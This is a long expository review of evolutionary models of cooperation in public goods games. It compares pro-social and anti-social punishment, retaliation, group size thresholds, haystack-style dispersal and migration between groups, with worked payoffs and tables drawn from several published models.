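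The benefit of helping, B, has no net effect. Help allows neighbours to have more offspring, but these compete for the same places as the helper's own, and the two effects cancel exactly. Punished defectors have fewer offspring, which leaves more places for the offspring of punishers and their relatives. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that these punishers succeed by harming local competitors who do not share their behaviour, and that helping serves only to identify those who do. They compare this to fire ants, in which workers with a particular gene kill queens that lack it.

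If C and K are 0.01 and P is 0.5, R has to exceed about 4%. This is easy to satisfy, since R is about 9% in groups of 50 from which a tenth of the offspring leave. If C and K are 0.1, R has to exceed 25%, which at the same rate of dispersal requires groups of roughly a dozen or fewer. The 25% threshold is a rough guide because the formula assumes that helping and punishing have small effects.

The result depends on individuals inheriting helping and punishing together. When offspring could inherit helping from one parent and punishing from another, and selection was weak, punishment spread only if punishers gained from it directly. Helping spread if the share of punishers exceeded C/P. In the model by Powers and colleagues, as in the 2003 simulations, pro-social punishment is a single strategy that individuals adopt or inherit whole.

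Lehmann and colleagues also point out that the 2003 model is very similar to theirs, except that it includes the extinction of groups, which by itself strongly favours helping. They calculate that, without extinction, pro-social punishers would spread less easily under the kind of imitation used in the 2003 model than under genetic inheritance. They conclude that explaining cooperation by punishment still requires individuals to interact with genetic or cultural relatives, so punishment is not an alternative to kinship.

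In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply to this and related papers. They argue that people often adopt successful behaviour much faster than genes can spread, and that this fast adaptation keeps groups in different stable states. They say their critics mostly assume that cultural adaptation is too slow, compared with migration, to have this effect. The objection applies to the 2007 model, whose calculations assume that migration is stronger than selection. Under that assumption, groups cannot stay in different stable states for long, so the model leaves out the process that Boyd and Richerson described.

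The two accounts are otherwise easier to reconcile than they appear in the debate. When a victorious group fills a defeated group's territory with copies of itself, the members of each group become more closely related in the sense Lehmann and colleagues use, so one can describe the outcome as a success of groups or of relatives. The remaining dispute is about how quickly people adopt local behaviour compared with how often they, or their ideas, move between groups.

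Migration is usually too strong for genetic differences between groups to persist, according to the review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020). Cultural differences can persist despite migration if newcomers conform or if groups punish those who break their rules. In the simulations in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (2018), conformity preserved cooperation when migration was low and newcomers had a strong tendency to adopt the majority's behaviour. A weaker tendency made cooperation disappear sooner, within about 100 time steps instead of several thousand, because newcomers copied defectors as soon as defectors were in the majority.

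*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), a field study of herding populations without central authorities, found that the social scale of cooperative norms matched the pattern of cultural differences. Cultural group selection predicts this, but the match is not strong evidence that competition spread the norms, because people could also share both norms and other customs by learning them from the same neighbours.

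### When groups contain anti-social punishers

In the 2003 simulations, Cooney's equations, and the model of Lehmann and colleagues, no one can punish cooperators. According to Powers and colleagues, some theorists had argued informally that a population divided into groups should favour pro-social punishment even if defectors could punish too.

How anti-social punishment affects competition between groups depends on how groups replace one another. A group consisting only of anti-social punishers has nobody to punish, so each member earns 1, the same as in a group of non-punishing defectors. Anti-social punishment therefore gives the group no advantage in a conflict decided by payoffs or by the share of cooperators. If a cooperative group wins and takes over the whole territory, no anti-social punishers remain to resist it.

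When members of different groups mix, pro-social punishers have much more difficulty displacing anti-social punishers than non-punishing defectors. With the costs used in 2003, pro-social punishers must make up more than 60% of a large group to have the advantage over anti-social punishers, compared with 40% against non-punishing defectors. The difference in the migration required is even larger. With the values used by Powers and colleagues, a group of anti-social punishers remains in its stable state unless pro-social punishers replace more than about 4.9% of its members per generation, which is about six times the inflow needed to convert a group of non-punishing defectors.

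Cooperative groups also become somewhat easier to overturn, since they can withstand an inflow of anti-social punishers only up to about 2.1%, compared with 2.7% for non-punishing defectors. Migration can therefore spread defection where it would otherwise have spread cooperation. Mixing is greatest when groups dissolve into a common pool and form again at random, as in the model of Powers and colleagues. This violates one of Boyd and Richerson's requirements, that a new group's founders come mainly from one surviving group.

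Competition might also discourage people from punishing cooperators, since such punishment weakens their own group. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants punished defectors more when their group competed with another than when it did not. The level of punishment of cooperators did not change. The experiment supports the idea that competition encourages pro-social punishment, but gives no reason to expect it to remove anti-social punishment.

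### When the punished hit back

Defectors can also punish only in retaliation. These retaliators contribute nothing and punish players who have punished them, but leave non-punishing cooperators alone. If every contributor is a pro-social punisher, the payoffs are the same with retaliators as with anti-social punishers, because everyone an anti-social punisher would punish has already punished the retaliator. With the usual values, the threshold share for pro-social punishers is 7/12 against either type.

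Once some contributors do not punish, the payoffs depend on whether defectors punish every contributor or only retaliate. Suppose that 30% of a large group are pro-social punishers, 30% are non-punishing cooperators and 40% are defectors. The table compares their payoffs in the two cases, assuming that retaliation has the same cost and does the same harm as other punishment.

| Strategy | Payoff if defectors punish all contributors | Payoff if defectors only retaliate |
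|---|---|---|
| Pro-social punisher | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Non-punishing cooperator | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| Punishing or retaliating defector | 1.33 | 1.36 |

Unprovoked punishment discourages contributing, while retaliation discourages punishing and so widens the advantage of cooperators who don't punish (second-order free riders) from 0.04 to 0.24. These cooperators even earn more than the retaliators as long as enough others keep punishing. But those punishers earn the least of all, so they become rarer, and defecting eventually becomes advantageous again.

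Janssen and Bushman's *Evolution of cooperation and altruistic punishment when retaliation is possible* (2008) examined retaliation in a population divided into groups. Adding retaliation to existing models prevented cooperation and pro-social punishment from evolving in larger populations, according to the model's entry in the CoMSES online library, *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation*. The model does not explain why anyone would retaliate. In the group described above, a defector who accepted punishment without retaliating would earn 1.39, slightly more than a retaliator. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (2012) objects that Janssen and Bushman assume that retaliators exist, in a setting where retaliation could not have evolved.

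Wolff's own explanation is that retaliation can pay in repeated games because it persuades punishers to stop. Players meet in groups of three, and after each round there is a fixed chance that the group plays another. Four types compete:

- Punishers contribute and punish defectors until someone retaliates, after which they no longer punish.
- Conditional cooperators never punish, and contribute as long as at least one other player did so in the previous round.
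- Reluctant cooperators start by defecting and become conditional cooperators once someone punishes them.
- Retaliators never contribute and always hit back.

In Wolff's main example, contributing has a net cost of 1 per round, and each act of punishment or retaliation costs 0.5 and does 1.5 units of harm. A retaliator who meets two punishers is punished twice and retaliates twice, at a total cost of 4. The punishers then stop punishing, but continue to contribute because each sees the other contributing. The retaliator can free ride for the rest of the game. Retaliating is better than contributing if the game lasts more than four rounds on average, so the chance of another round must exceed 75%.

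When the chance of another round is 60%, punishers can resist retaliators, and the population ends in either cooperation or defection depending on where it starts. When the chance is 80%, retaliators can invade a population of punishers. A different cooperative state is then possible, in which half the population are conditional cooperators, half are defecting types, and nobody punishes. A population that starts in defection can reach this state only if conditional cooperators first come to make up more than one sixth of it.

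From one of Wolff's starting points, the population reached the partly cooperative state only if it initially included punishers, who then died out. Punishment can determine which stable state a population reaches even if no punishers remain in it. A small, steady supply of mutants made punishment useful for longer. With a mutation rate of 1%, 60% of players contributed in the first round and 53% in later rounds, compared with 50% and 37.5% without mutation. When the chance of another round was lower, rare mutations instead produced cycles, with short periods of cooperation between longer periods of defection.

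Wolff left out unprovoked punishment of cooperators because experiments designed to separate it from retaliation had not found it. In the partly cooperative state, conditional cooperators survive alongside defectors who have no reason to harm them. Defectors who punished all contributors would harm conditional cooperators even after the last pro-social punisher had disappeared.

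## How group size changes the outcome

Dividing a population into small groups can save cooperation when one large group would end in defection, even if the groups form at random and last only one generation.

### The life cycle of the model

The group-structured model of Powers and colleagues repeats a cycle. It starts with a pool of N individuals, 500 in the main simulations.

1. Founders leave the pool at random to form groups of size n. With n = 5 there are 100 groups.
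2. Members of each group play the game and reproduce for T generations, and nothing limits how large a group can grow.
3. All groups dissolve, and their members enter a single pool.
4. The pool shrinks back to 500 individuals, with each strategy keeping its share.
5. Each individual has a 1% chance of mutating to one of the other three strategies.

Groups compete in the third step. With B = 0.9, C = K = 0.1 and P = 0.5, five defectors become 10 individuals after one generation, while five pro-social punishers become 14. Cooperative groups therefore contribute more individuals to the next pool, although groups never fight or replace one another.

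In the simplest case, T = 1, groups dissolve after every generation. Wilson called this population structure "trait-groups" in *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976). His examples include caterpillars, which live on one or a few plants before becoming butterflies that range over whole fields. The case also resembles an experiment in which strangers play a public goods game once and never meet again.

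### Why small groups favour contributors

A contributor's own share of the benefit is B/n, which is 0.18 in a group of five and 0.045 in a group of 20. In groups smaller than B/C, which is 9 here, this share exceeds the cost of contributing, so cooperation spreads without punishment.

Small groups also differ more from one another. If a share x of a large pool contributes, the variance of that share across randomly founded groups of size n is x(1 − x)/n. When half the pool contributes, the share in a group typically differs from 50% by about 22 percentage points if n = 5, 17 if n = 9, 11 if n = 20 and 7 if n = 50. The differences are slightly smaller when founders come from a pool of only 500, and they vanish when one group includes the whole pool.

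These differences let the contributors' share of the population rise even while their share of every group falls. Suppose nobody punishes, and one group of five starts with four contributors and another with one.

| | Contributors, before and after | Defectors, before and after | Contributors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4 → 10.48 | 1 → 2.72 | 80% → 79.4% |
| Second group | 1 → 2.08 | 4 → 8.72 | 20% → 19.3% |
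| Both together | 5 → 12.56 | 5 → 11.44 | 50% → 52.3% |

Defectors do better than contributors within each group, but the first group grows more, and most of its members are contributors.

It is tempting to count the returned share B/n and the variance between groups as separate advantages, but for T = 1 they are the same advantage. A group's average payoff rises by B − C as its share of contributors goes from zero to one, while within a group each contributor earns C less than a defector. Weighting the first effect by the variance between groups and the second by the average variance within them gives

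(B − C)·x(1 − x)/n − C·x(1 − x)(n − 1)/n = x(1 − x)(B/n − C).

The result is positive exactly when B/n exceeds C. In randomly formed groups, contributors' companions are no more cooperative than defectors', so the only difference is that a contributor's group always includes that contributor.

Small random groups would therefore not help if contributors got nothing back from their own contributions. In *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution*, Pepper (2000) distinguishes "whole-group" traits, whose benefits the actor shares, from "other-only" traits, whose benefits go entirely to others. Relatedness depends on average group size only for whole-group traits. In the model by Lehmann and colleagues, help goes only to others. If groups form at random in every generation, pro-social punishers need a share above (C + K)/(P + K), whatever the group size.

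### Thresholds for groups of any size

When players punish, the same kind of comparison gives a threshold that depends on n. Consider a pro-social punisher and a non-punishing defector, each with n − 1 companions drawn at random from a large pool in which a share x are pro-social punishers and the rest are non-punishing defectors. On average, both get the same benefit from their companions' contributions. The punisher also gets B/n back, pays C, and spends K(1 − x)(n − 1)/n on punishing. The defector loses Px(n − 1)/n. Because the payoffs are linear, these averages are enough to decide which strategy grows faster. Pro-social punishers do so when

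B/n − C − K(1 − x)(n − 1)/n > −Px(n − 1)/n.

Solving for x gives equation 13 of Powers and colleagues:

x > (Cn − B)/((n − 1)(P + K)) + K/(P + K).

The same steps give their equation 16, for non-punishing cooperators against anti-social punishers:

x > (Cn − B)/((n − 1)(P + K)) + P/(P + K).

Equation 19, for pro-social against anti-social punishers, is

x > (Cn − B)/(2(n − 1)(P + K)) + 1/2.

All three thresholds are the large-group thresholds with C replaced by (Cn − B)/(n − 1), which one can think of as the net cost of contributing in a group of size n. With the usual values, this net cost is −0.1 for n = 5, zero for n = 9, about 0.06 for n = 20 and about 0.08 for n = 50. It approaches 0.1 as n grows.

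| Contest | n = 5 | n = 9 | n = 20 | n = 50 | Very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-punishing cooperators against non-punishing defectors | any share | tie | none | none | none |
| Pro-social punishers against non-punishing defectors | 0% | 17% | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Non-punishing cooperators against anti-social punishers | 67% | 83% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Pro-social punishers against anti-social punishers | 42% | 50% | 55% | 57% | 58% |

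In groups of five, pro-social punishers can spread among non-punishing defectors from almost any starting share. A lone punisher gains a net 0.08 by contributing and loses 0.08 by punishing four defectors, so the two strategies tie, and any additional punisher gives pro-social punishment the advantage. Non-punishing cooperators must still start at more than two thirds of the population to overcome anti-social punishers, even though contributors in a group of five get back more than they contribute.

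The threshold between the two kinds of punisher is exactly one half when n = B/C. At that group size the net cost of contributing is zero, so the two sides have the same costs and do each other the same harm, and the larger side wins. Pro-social punishers can win as a minority in smaller groups but need a majority in larger ones.

When all four strategies start at 25%, the same symmetry makes the two kinds of punishment cancel out, so contributors and defectors differ only by the net cost of contributing. If that cost is negative, contributors gain ground. Anti-social punishers then have more people to punish and pro-social punishers have fewer, so the contributors' advantage grows. If the net cost is positive, the same process favours defectors.

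### The simulated limits of 9, 7 and 14

Powers and colleagues simulated the full model with T = 1 and compared different starting populations. To exclude a type of punisher, they replaced it in the starting population with its non-punishing counterpart.

| Punishers present at the start | Starting shares | Cooperation wins in groups smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 25% of each strategy | 9 |
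| Only anti-social | 50% non-punishing cooperators, 25% anti-social punishers, 25% non-punishing defectors | 7 |
| Only pro-social | 25% pro-social punishers, 25% non-punishing cooperators, 50% non-punishing defectors | 14 |

With both kinds of punisher, the limit is the same as in the classic result without punishment. The paper's text gives B = 0.1 and C = 0.9 here, but these values are swapped. The stated limit of 9 and the rest of the paper show that B is 0.9 and C is 0.1. With the printed values, B/C would be one ninth, and contributing would not be worthwhile in a group of any size.

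The limit of 9 did not depend on how effective punishment was relative to its cost. It held even when punishing cost as much as the harm it did, with P and K both at 0.1, because a change in P or K affects both sides equally. Changing B or C does move the limit. If B doubled to 1.8, cooperation would win in groups of up to 17.

When the only punishers are anti-social, cooperation can fail in groups where contributing would otherwise be profitable. In a group of six, a contributor gains a net 0.05 from their own contribution but at first loses about 0.10 to punishment. In a calculation that iterates the average payoffs without mutation, cooperators fall from 50% to about 15% of the population, while non-punishing defectors, who save the cost of punishing, displace the anti-social punishers. Once anti-social punishers make up less than 12% of the population, contributing is profitable again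 and cooperation recovers. In a group of seven, the net gain from contributing is only about 0.03, and cooperators disappear before anti-social punishers become rare enough, which matches the group-size limit in the simulations.

When only pro-social punishers are present, cooperation prevails in groups of up to 13, even though contributors in groups larger than 9 get back less than they put in. Biologists call such a contribution strongly altruistic because it lowers the contributor's own payoff, not just their payoff relative to others. Punishment offsets this loss, making it better for the individual to contribute.

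Cooperation also lasts in these groups. Pro-social punishers and non-punishing cooperators form a stable mixture despite mutation, whereas cooperation collapses in a single large group. Powers and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance between groups, since groups with more defectors add fewer individuals to the pool. Because the net cost of contributing is lower in smaller groups, the lead that pro-social punishers need over anti-social punishers shrinks from 20 points in a very large group to about 7 points in a group of 13. In a group smaller than 9, contributing benefits the contributor even without punishers. Second-order free riders can therefore become much more common before defection becomes advantageous.

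The limit of 14 has no simple formula, because it depends on whether defectors disappear before pro-social punishers become too rare. Iterating the average payoffs from the same start leads to cooperation in groups of 14 and defection in groups of 20. This puts the boundary close to the simulated one, which mutation and chance may lower a little. Adding anti-social punishers therefore removes cooperation from groups of 9 to 13, where pro-social punishment would otherwise maintain it.

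### How the limits depend on the assumptions

Random founding is less favourable to cooperation than any other founding rule, except those that spread contributors more evenly than chance would. Wilson showed that altruism that requires a greater sacrifice can spread if groups differ more than they would by chance. In one example, insects lay their eggs in randomly formed groups, and the larvae in each group then interact. The groups of larvae differ as much as the groups of mothers did, which is more than chance would produce in groups with so many more members.

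If five founding families each have nine members who share a strategy, the group has 45 members, but each family receives a fifth of the benefit of its own contributions. Contributing is therefore advantageous under the same condition as in a group of five individuals. Families likewise replace individuals in all the thresholds above. The number of independent founders matters more than the number of members, so the limits of 9 and 14 would be too low for groups founded by relatives or by people who had already adopted the same behaviour.

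Assuming a linear good is a stronger restriction. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, knew of no linear public goods outside behavioural experiments, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) says they are probably the exception in nature. Many goods need a minimum number of contributors, or gain little from additional ones. Suppose a group of three gets a benefit only if at least two members contribute, and contributing costs 32% of what each member then receives. If contributors start at more than 20% of the population, their share settles at 80% without any punishment.

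Group size also has a different effect with such goods. If one volunteer is enough and volunteering costs a tenth of the benefit, about 44% of players volunteer in groups of five but fewer than 5% in groups of 50. Yet the larger groups obtain the good almost as often, about 90% of the time compared with 94% for the smaller ones. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024), where the return also grows nonlinearly with the number of cooperators, cooperation rose, fell and then rose again as groups grew. The limits for a linear good therefore don't support a general rule that large groups cooperate less. Powers and colleagues respond that whether a real dilemma is linear should be settled case by case.

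The limit with both punishers exactly matches the limit without punishment only when all strategies start at equal shares. When only the two kinds of punisher compete, groups of 20 end in cooperation if pro-social punishers start at 60%, and groups of five end in defection if anti-social punishers start at 60%. The limit of 9 is therefore a useful reference point, but no single group size separates cooperation from defection for every starting population. Powers and colleagues suggest that a strategy starting below its threshold might still reach it by chance, for example while a fluctuating population is temporarily below the number its environment can support.

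The assumption that harm depends on the proportion of punishers affects the thresholds but not the limit of 9. If every punisher instead did a fixed amount of harm to each target at a fixed cost per target, with both matching the usual values in a group of 9, total harm and total cost would be more than five times as large in a group of 50. The threshold for pro-social punishers would fall from 31% to 19% against non-punishing defectors, but only from 57% to 51% against anti-social punishers, because they would punish more strongly too. If all four strategies started with equal shares, contributors would still have the advantage only in groups smaller than 9.

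Punishment also has to be costly for second-order free riding to weaken it. In *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, Bryson, Mitchell and Powers ran the model with a benefit of 0.1 for punishing, which they suggest could represent higher social status. Groups had 15 founders and re-formed every generation, and P was 0.3. Anti-social punishers then did better than pro-social ones. This outcome fits Equation 19, which puts the threshold for pro-social punishers at about 61% with these values.

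The remaining objection is that a large society may consist of many smaller circles that each share their own public goods, because of social hierarchy or because the goods are available only in certain places. The number of people who share a good could then be well below the size of the society. Powers and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that pro-social punishment may be unnecessary in that case, because contributing may already benefit the contributor in such small circles. They therefore study goods that all members of a large group share equally, for which punishment would be needed. They argue that if punishment can sustain cooperation only in small groups, it cannot explain cooperation in these large groups among people with low relatedness.

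Their reply is weaker when anti-social punishers are present. In groups of seven or eight, contributing raises a player's own payoff if nobody punishes, but their own simulations ended in defection when only anti-social punishers were present at the start. Adding an equal number of pro-social punishers restored cooperation. Pro-social punishment can therefore matter even in groups small enough for contributing to benefit the contributor, because it offsets the punishment of cooperators.

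## How the frequency of dispersal changes the outcome

If groups stay together for more than one generation, selection has time to move each group towards a stable state of its own. Whether this helps cooperation depends on whether the groups have a cooperative stable state.

### The haystack model

Biologists call this population structure a haystack model, after an example that John Maynard Smith published in 1964. As Herold (2010) recounts in *Carrot or Stick*, mice live and breed in separate haystacks over the summer. When the haystacks disappear at harvest time, the mice mix completely in the meadow, then colonise new haystacks the next summer. The dispersal interval T corresponds to the number of generations that mice spend in one haystack.

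Without punishment, a long interval between dispersals usually destroys cooperation. Defectors grow faster than contributors in every mixed group, so the only stable state is for everyone to defect. With B = 0.9 and C = 0.1, a group that starts with four contributors and one defector is half defectors after about 35 generations. Frequent dispersal can prevent this by breaking groups up while the more cooperative ones are still growing quickly.

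Given enough time, only groups that start with no defectors stay cooperative. If half the pool defects, about 3% of groups of five start with none, but only one in a million groups of 20 do.

### Why punishment reverses the effect

A group with pro-social punishers can start with several defectors and still become more cooperative. In a group of only pro-social punishers and non-punishing defectors, this happens when the share of punishers is above one third, at the usual parameter values. A longer interval between dispersals gives groups above this threshold more time to approach full cooperation, and groups below it more time to approach full defection.

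Less frequent dispersal gives cooperative groups more time to outgrow the others. In the model of Powers and colleagues, a group of pro-social punishers multiplies by 2.8 in each generation and a group of defectors by 2. If both groups start at the same size, the cooperative group is 1.4 times as large as the defector group after one generation and 1.4^T times as large after T generations. It is about 5 times as large after five generations and 29 times as large after ten.

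Most groups start with a mixture, so their lead is smaller. The following table shows four groups of ten founders. Across the four groups, a quarter of the founders are pro-social punishers, and the groups differ about as much as we would expect by chance.

| Founders | Members after 10 generations | Punishers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 punishers, 5 defectors | 41,400 | 64% |
| 2 punishers, 8 defectors | 13,200 | 13% |
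| 2 punishers, 8 defectors | 13,200 | 13% |
| 1 punisher, 9 defectors | 11,200 | 5% |
| All four groups together | 79,000 | 39% |

The punishers' share falls in three of the four groups, but the first group grows so much larger that their share of the whole population rises from 25% to 39%. If groups of ten instead re-formed at random after every generation, the punishers' share would reach only about 29% in the same time.

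Groups that start just above the threshold change slowly. In a group that starts with four punishers and six defectors, punishers take about 14 generations to make up half the group and about 38 to reach 90%. Such groups gain little when only a few generations pass between dispersal events.

A long interval between dispersals also makes second-order free riding less harmful. Suppose two groups each start with eight contributors and two non-punishing defectors, and half the contributors punish in one group while none do in the other. The group without punishers is slightly larger for the first ten generations, because nobody in it incurs losses from punishment. But defectors spread in that group and decline in the other, so after ten generations contributors make up 73% of the group without punishers and 85% of the group with them. From the eleventh generation on, the group with punishers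 is larger, and competition between groups favours punishing as well as contributing.

### How many groups start above the threshold

A long interval between dispersals can help cooperation only if some groups start in the basin of attraction of the cooperative state. If pro-social punishers make up 25% of the pool, the average group is below the threshold of one third, but some groups exceed it by chance.

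Anti-social punishers raise the threshold, which is roughly 5/12 (42%) when the three strategies other than pro-social punishment start equally common. The table shows the chance that a group drawn at random from a large pool starts above each threshold.

| Founders | Above 1/3 | Above 5/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 8% |
| 20 | 21% | 4% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.6% |

The first two rows are close in the middle column because founders come in whole numbers. A group of ten needs four pro-social punishers (40% of its members) to exceed one third, while a group of 20 needs seven (35%).

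When a pool of 500 individuals forms 25 groups of 20, on average about five groups start above the lower threshold of one third, but only one starts above the higher threshold of 5/12. If the pool instead forms ten groups of 50, about one group starts above the lower threshold, and a group above the higher threshold appears only about once in 20 cycles. Anti-social punishers therefore matter most when groups are large, because large groups vary too little for many groups to reach a higher threshold.

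These figures are a simplification, because the outcome also depends on the rest of the group's composition. A group with three pro-social punishers, six non-punishing cooperators and one non-punishing defector starts below one third, but selection still removes the defectors. A group with five pro-social and five anti-social punishers starts above 5/12 but ends in defection, because the threshold is 7/12 when those are the only two strategies.

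If all the defectors in the earlier example's four groups are anti-social punishers, the share of pro-social punishers falls in every group. In the group that starts evenly split, it falls to 27% after ten generations, and the group grows to only about 13,000 members instead of 41,400. Across all four groups, it falls from 25% to 9%. Re-forming the groups every generation would have reduced it to about 4%, so the longer interval still helps pro-social punishers, but not enough to make them spread. These conditions are less favorable to pro-social punishers than those in the simulations by Powers and colleagues, where anti-social punishers start as only a third of the other players.

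### Simulations with longer intervals

Powers and colleagues varied both group size and the dispersal interval. They ran 100 simulations for each combination and counted a run as a success for cooperation if pro-social punishers and non-punishing cooperators together made up more than 75% of the population after 1,000 cycles. They used the same starting populations, with and without anti-social punishers, as in the simulations with T = 1.

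Without anti-social punishers, cooperation succeeded in larger groups as the interval between dispersals grew. But in very large groups, even a long interval might not be enough, because too few groups started above the threshold. Adding anti-social punishers greatly reduced the range of group sizes in which cooperation succeeded at a given interval. Lengthening the interval still extended that range, but by less than it did without them.

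The model makes long intervals look especially favourable partly because nothing limits growth. Ten pro-social punishers would have almost nine billion descendants after 20 generations. If food or space capped every group at the same size, cooperative groups would send out no more members than other groups once all were full, and waiting longer would stop increasing their advantage.

Mutation happens once per cycle, however long the cycle lasts, so individuals mutate a tenth as often per generation when T is 10 as when T is 1. New defectors and second-order free riders therefore arise less often relative to the time selection has to remove defectors. Some of the benefit of a longer interval may come from this lower mutation rate rather than from the growth of cooperative groups. Simulations with a constant mutation rate per generation could separate the two effects.

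### How effective punishment has to be

Lowering the benefit of contributing relative to its cost reduced the largest group size in which cooperation succeeded, with or without anti-social punishers. With K at 0.1 and P at 0.5, anti-social punishers reduced that size further at every benefit-to-cost ratio that Powers and colleagues report.

The strength of punishment mattered more. Raising P while holding K at 0.1 increased the effect of anti-social punishers, as the thresholds for pairs of strategies would suggest.

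When P was below 0.4 and K was 0.1, adding anti-social punishers made no difference to the range of group sizes in which cooperation evolved. The thresholds alone do not predict this, because they still differ. At P = 0.3, for example, pro-social punishers need 50% of a large group to overcome non-punishing defectors and about 63% to overcome anti-social punishers.

A likely explanation is that weak pro-social punishment rescues so few groups that anti-social punishers have little to undo. At P = 0.4, the threshold against non-punishing defectors is already 40%, and only about 4% of groups of 20 start above it when a quarter of the pool are pro-social punishers. The same share start above the 5/12 threshold that applies when P = 0.5 and anti-social punishers are present.

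The result limits how widely the main finding applies. With K at 0.1, a P of 0.4 means punishment harms its target four times as much as it harms the punisher. The ratio was three in Wolff's model of retaliation. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is very hard to measure in real populations. They cite a common view that people can punish effectively with little harm to themselves, using anything from gossip to weapons. If that view is wrong, anti-social punishers may make little difference to how the dispersal interval affects cooperation, but pro-social punishment would also do less to support cooperation.

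### When behaviour adjusts faster than preferences evolve

Herold (2012), in *Carrot or Stick?*, also found that a population divided into temporary groups ends up with either only punishers or none. The mechanism differs because players in this model inherit preferences and adapt their behaviour to their group.

Each group contains equal numbers of proposers and responders, who meet in random pairs. A proposer can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff and benefits the responder, or defect. The responder sees the choice and can punish a defection at a loss to itself. Proposers don't know what any particular responder would do, but they know how many responders in their group are punishers. If there are enough, proposers cooperate and the punishers never have to punish.

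Suppose each group has five responders, and proposers cooperate if at least three responders are punishers. Cooperation is worth 1 to a responder, and punishing a defection costs 0.5. A responder's type then changes the proposers' behaviour only if exactly two of the other four responders are punishers, in which case a punisher earns 1 more than a non-punisher would. If fewer than two of the others are punishers, proposers defect anyway and a punisher loses 0.5. If more than two are, proposers cooperate anyway and both types earn the same.

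Let x be the share of punishers among responders in the whole population. Punishers do better on average when

6x²(1 − x)² > 0.5[(1 − x)⁴ + 4x(1 − x)³].

The left side is the chance of being decisive times the gain of 1. The right side is the chance of having to punish in vain times the cost of punishing. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so punishers take over if they start above that share and disappear if they start below it. Without groups, a single responder cannot influence proposers' behaviour. Selection then reliably returns the population only to the state without punishers.

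The dispersal interval has almost no effect on this result. In the main version of Herold's model, the mix of preferences in a group stays fixed until the groups dissolve, and proposers behave the same way in every period. If proposers have to learn from experience how many punishers there are, groups must last long enough for them to do so. If preferences also evolve within groups, they must evolve slowly compared with how often groups re-form. Learning makes some groups cooperative and others not, whereas in the model of Powers and colleagues, selection within groups must produce this difference.

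Responders in Herold's model cannot punish cooperation, because Herold argues that such behaviour could not survive in randomly formed groups. The argument is plausible for this game. Responders who punished cooperating proposers would lower their own payoff to discourage behaviour that benefits responders. They would also harm only proposers, while the spread of responder preferences depends on how well responders do relative to each other. But in a public goods game, anti-social punishers harm contributors in the same group who are their direct competitors, and can gain on them even though everyone ends up poorer. Herold's result therefore does not show that anti-social punishment would disappear from the groups that Powers and colleagues study.

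In the model, punishers can spread from low numbers if responders can also reward cooperation. Rewarders can invade a population of purely self-interested players. Rewarding lowers a responder's payoff only slightly when few proposers cooperate, while punishing lowers it only slightly when most do. Rewarders can therefore make enough groups cooperative for punishers to start spreading, after which punishers may replace both the rewarders and the self-interested players. Sawa (2022), in *The Evolution of Preferences in a Haystack Model with Finite Populations*, studies the same game in a finite population, again with punishment only for defection.

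### Continuous migration instead of periodic dispersal

In many real populations, individuals move between groups one at a time, without the groups dissolving. *Cooperation and punishment in community-structured populations with migration* (Kaiping, Cox and Sluckin, 2016) compares three kinds of contact between groups of constant size. In the first, individuals migrated regardless of payoff. In the second, whole groups replaced each other, with better odds for the group with the higher average payoff. In the third, individuals' offspring could replace members of other groups, with better odds for parents with higher payoffs.

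Migration that ignored payoffs hardly changed the conditions under which cooperation prevailed. It only made the transition between cooperation and defection more abrupt. Replacing whole groups supported cooperation over much of the range of conditions. Payoff-based migration could also support it, but over a smaller range.

The simulations in Kaiping (2016), *Challenges and applications of computational models in theoretical anthropology*, used 20 groups of 20, with B = 2.4, C = 0.8, K = 10 and P = 20 in the notation used here. In isolated groups, defectors were the most common type. When whole groups could replace each other, the population was split almost evenly between punishers and non-punishing cooperators, with very few defectors. Payoff-based migration had a weak effect at its standard strength, but it suppressed defection over a wide range of punishment costs when payoffs had twice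 as much influence on who replaced whom.

Very frequent payoff-based migration brought back high levels of defection. The population then behaved like a single large one in which people interact in small, rapidly changing groups. This resembles dispersal after every generation (T = 1), which favours contributing without punishment only in groups smaller than B/C. Here B/C is 3, so groups of 20 are far too large to meet this condition.

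An earlier model with 20 groups of ten suggests that very rare migration does not help either. In this model, from *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox, 2015), individuals with higher payoffs also spread between groups more easily. A little migration slightly increased defection. As migration increased further, non-punishing cooperators became more common, and then punishers did. At very high levels of migration, cooperation declined again, until about two thirds of the population were defectors and one third punishers.

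Payoff-based migration is thus only partly equivalent to periodic dispersal. Both mix the groups and let successful groups spread their members' strategies. But a successful haystack group grows, and all its members disperse when it dissolves. A group of constant size cannot accumulate members, so if migrants are rare, a cooperative group has little influence on the others, however long it has been cooperative.

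Complete dispersal and migration also create cooperative groups differently. With Kaiping's values, pro-social punishers have the advantage over non-punishing defectors within a group only if their share exceeds 36%, which means at least eight punishers in a group of 20. Complete dispersal forms new random groups each time, and some of these may start above this threshold. A migrant usually arrives alone, and selection does not favour a single punisher who joins 19 defectors until enough others accumulate through chance, mutation or further migration.

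A larger benefit from contributions can also favour either cooperation or defection. Powers and colleagues found that cooperation evolved in larger groups when B was higher relative to C. In Kaiping and colleagues' 2015 model, a higher multiplier on contributions favoured defection. One possible reason is that a defector in a cooperative group earns more than anyone else in the population, and a higher multiplier widens this defector's lead over members of less cooperative groups. Under payoff-based migration, defectors from cooperative groups then spread to other groups more successfully.

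In these migration models, no one can punish cooperators. If all the defectors in Kaiping's groups could do so at the same cost and with the same effect, the threshold for pro-social punishers would rise from 36% to about 51%. A group of 20 would then need 11 pro-social punishers instead of eight before selection within the group favoured them.

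## Opting out of the game and frequent mutation

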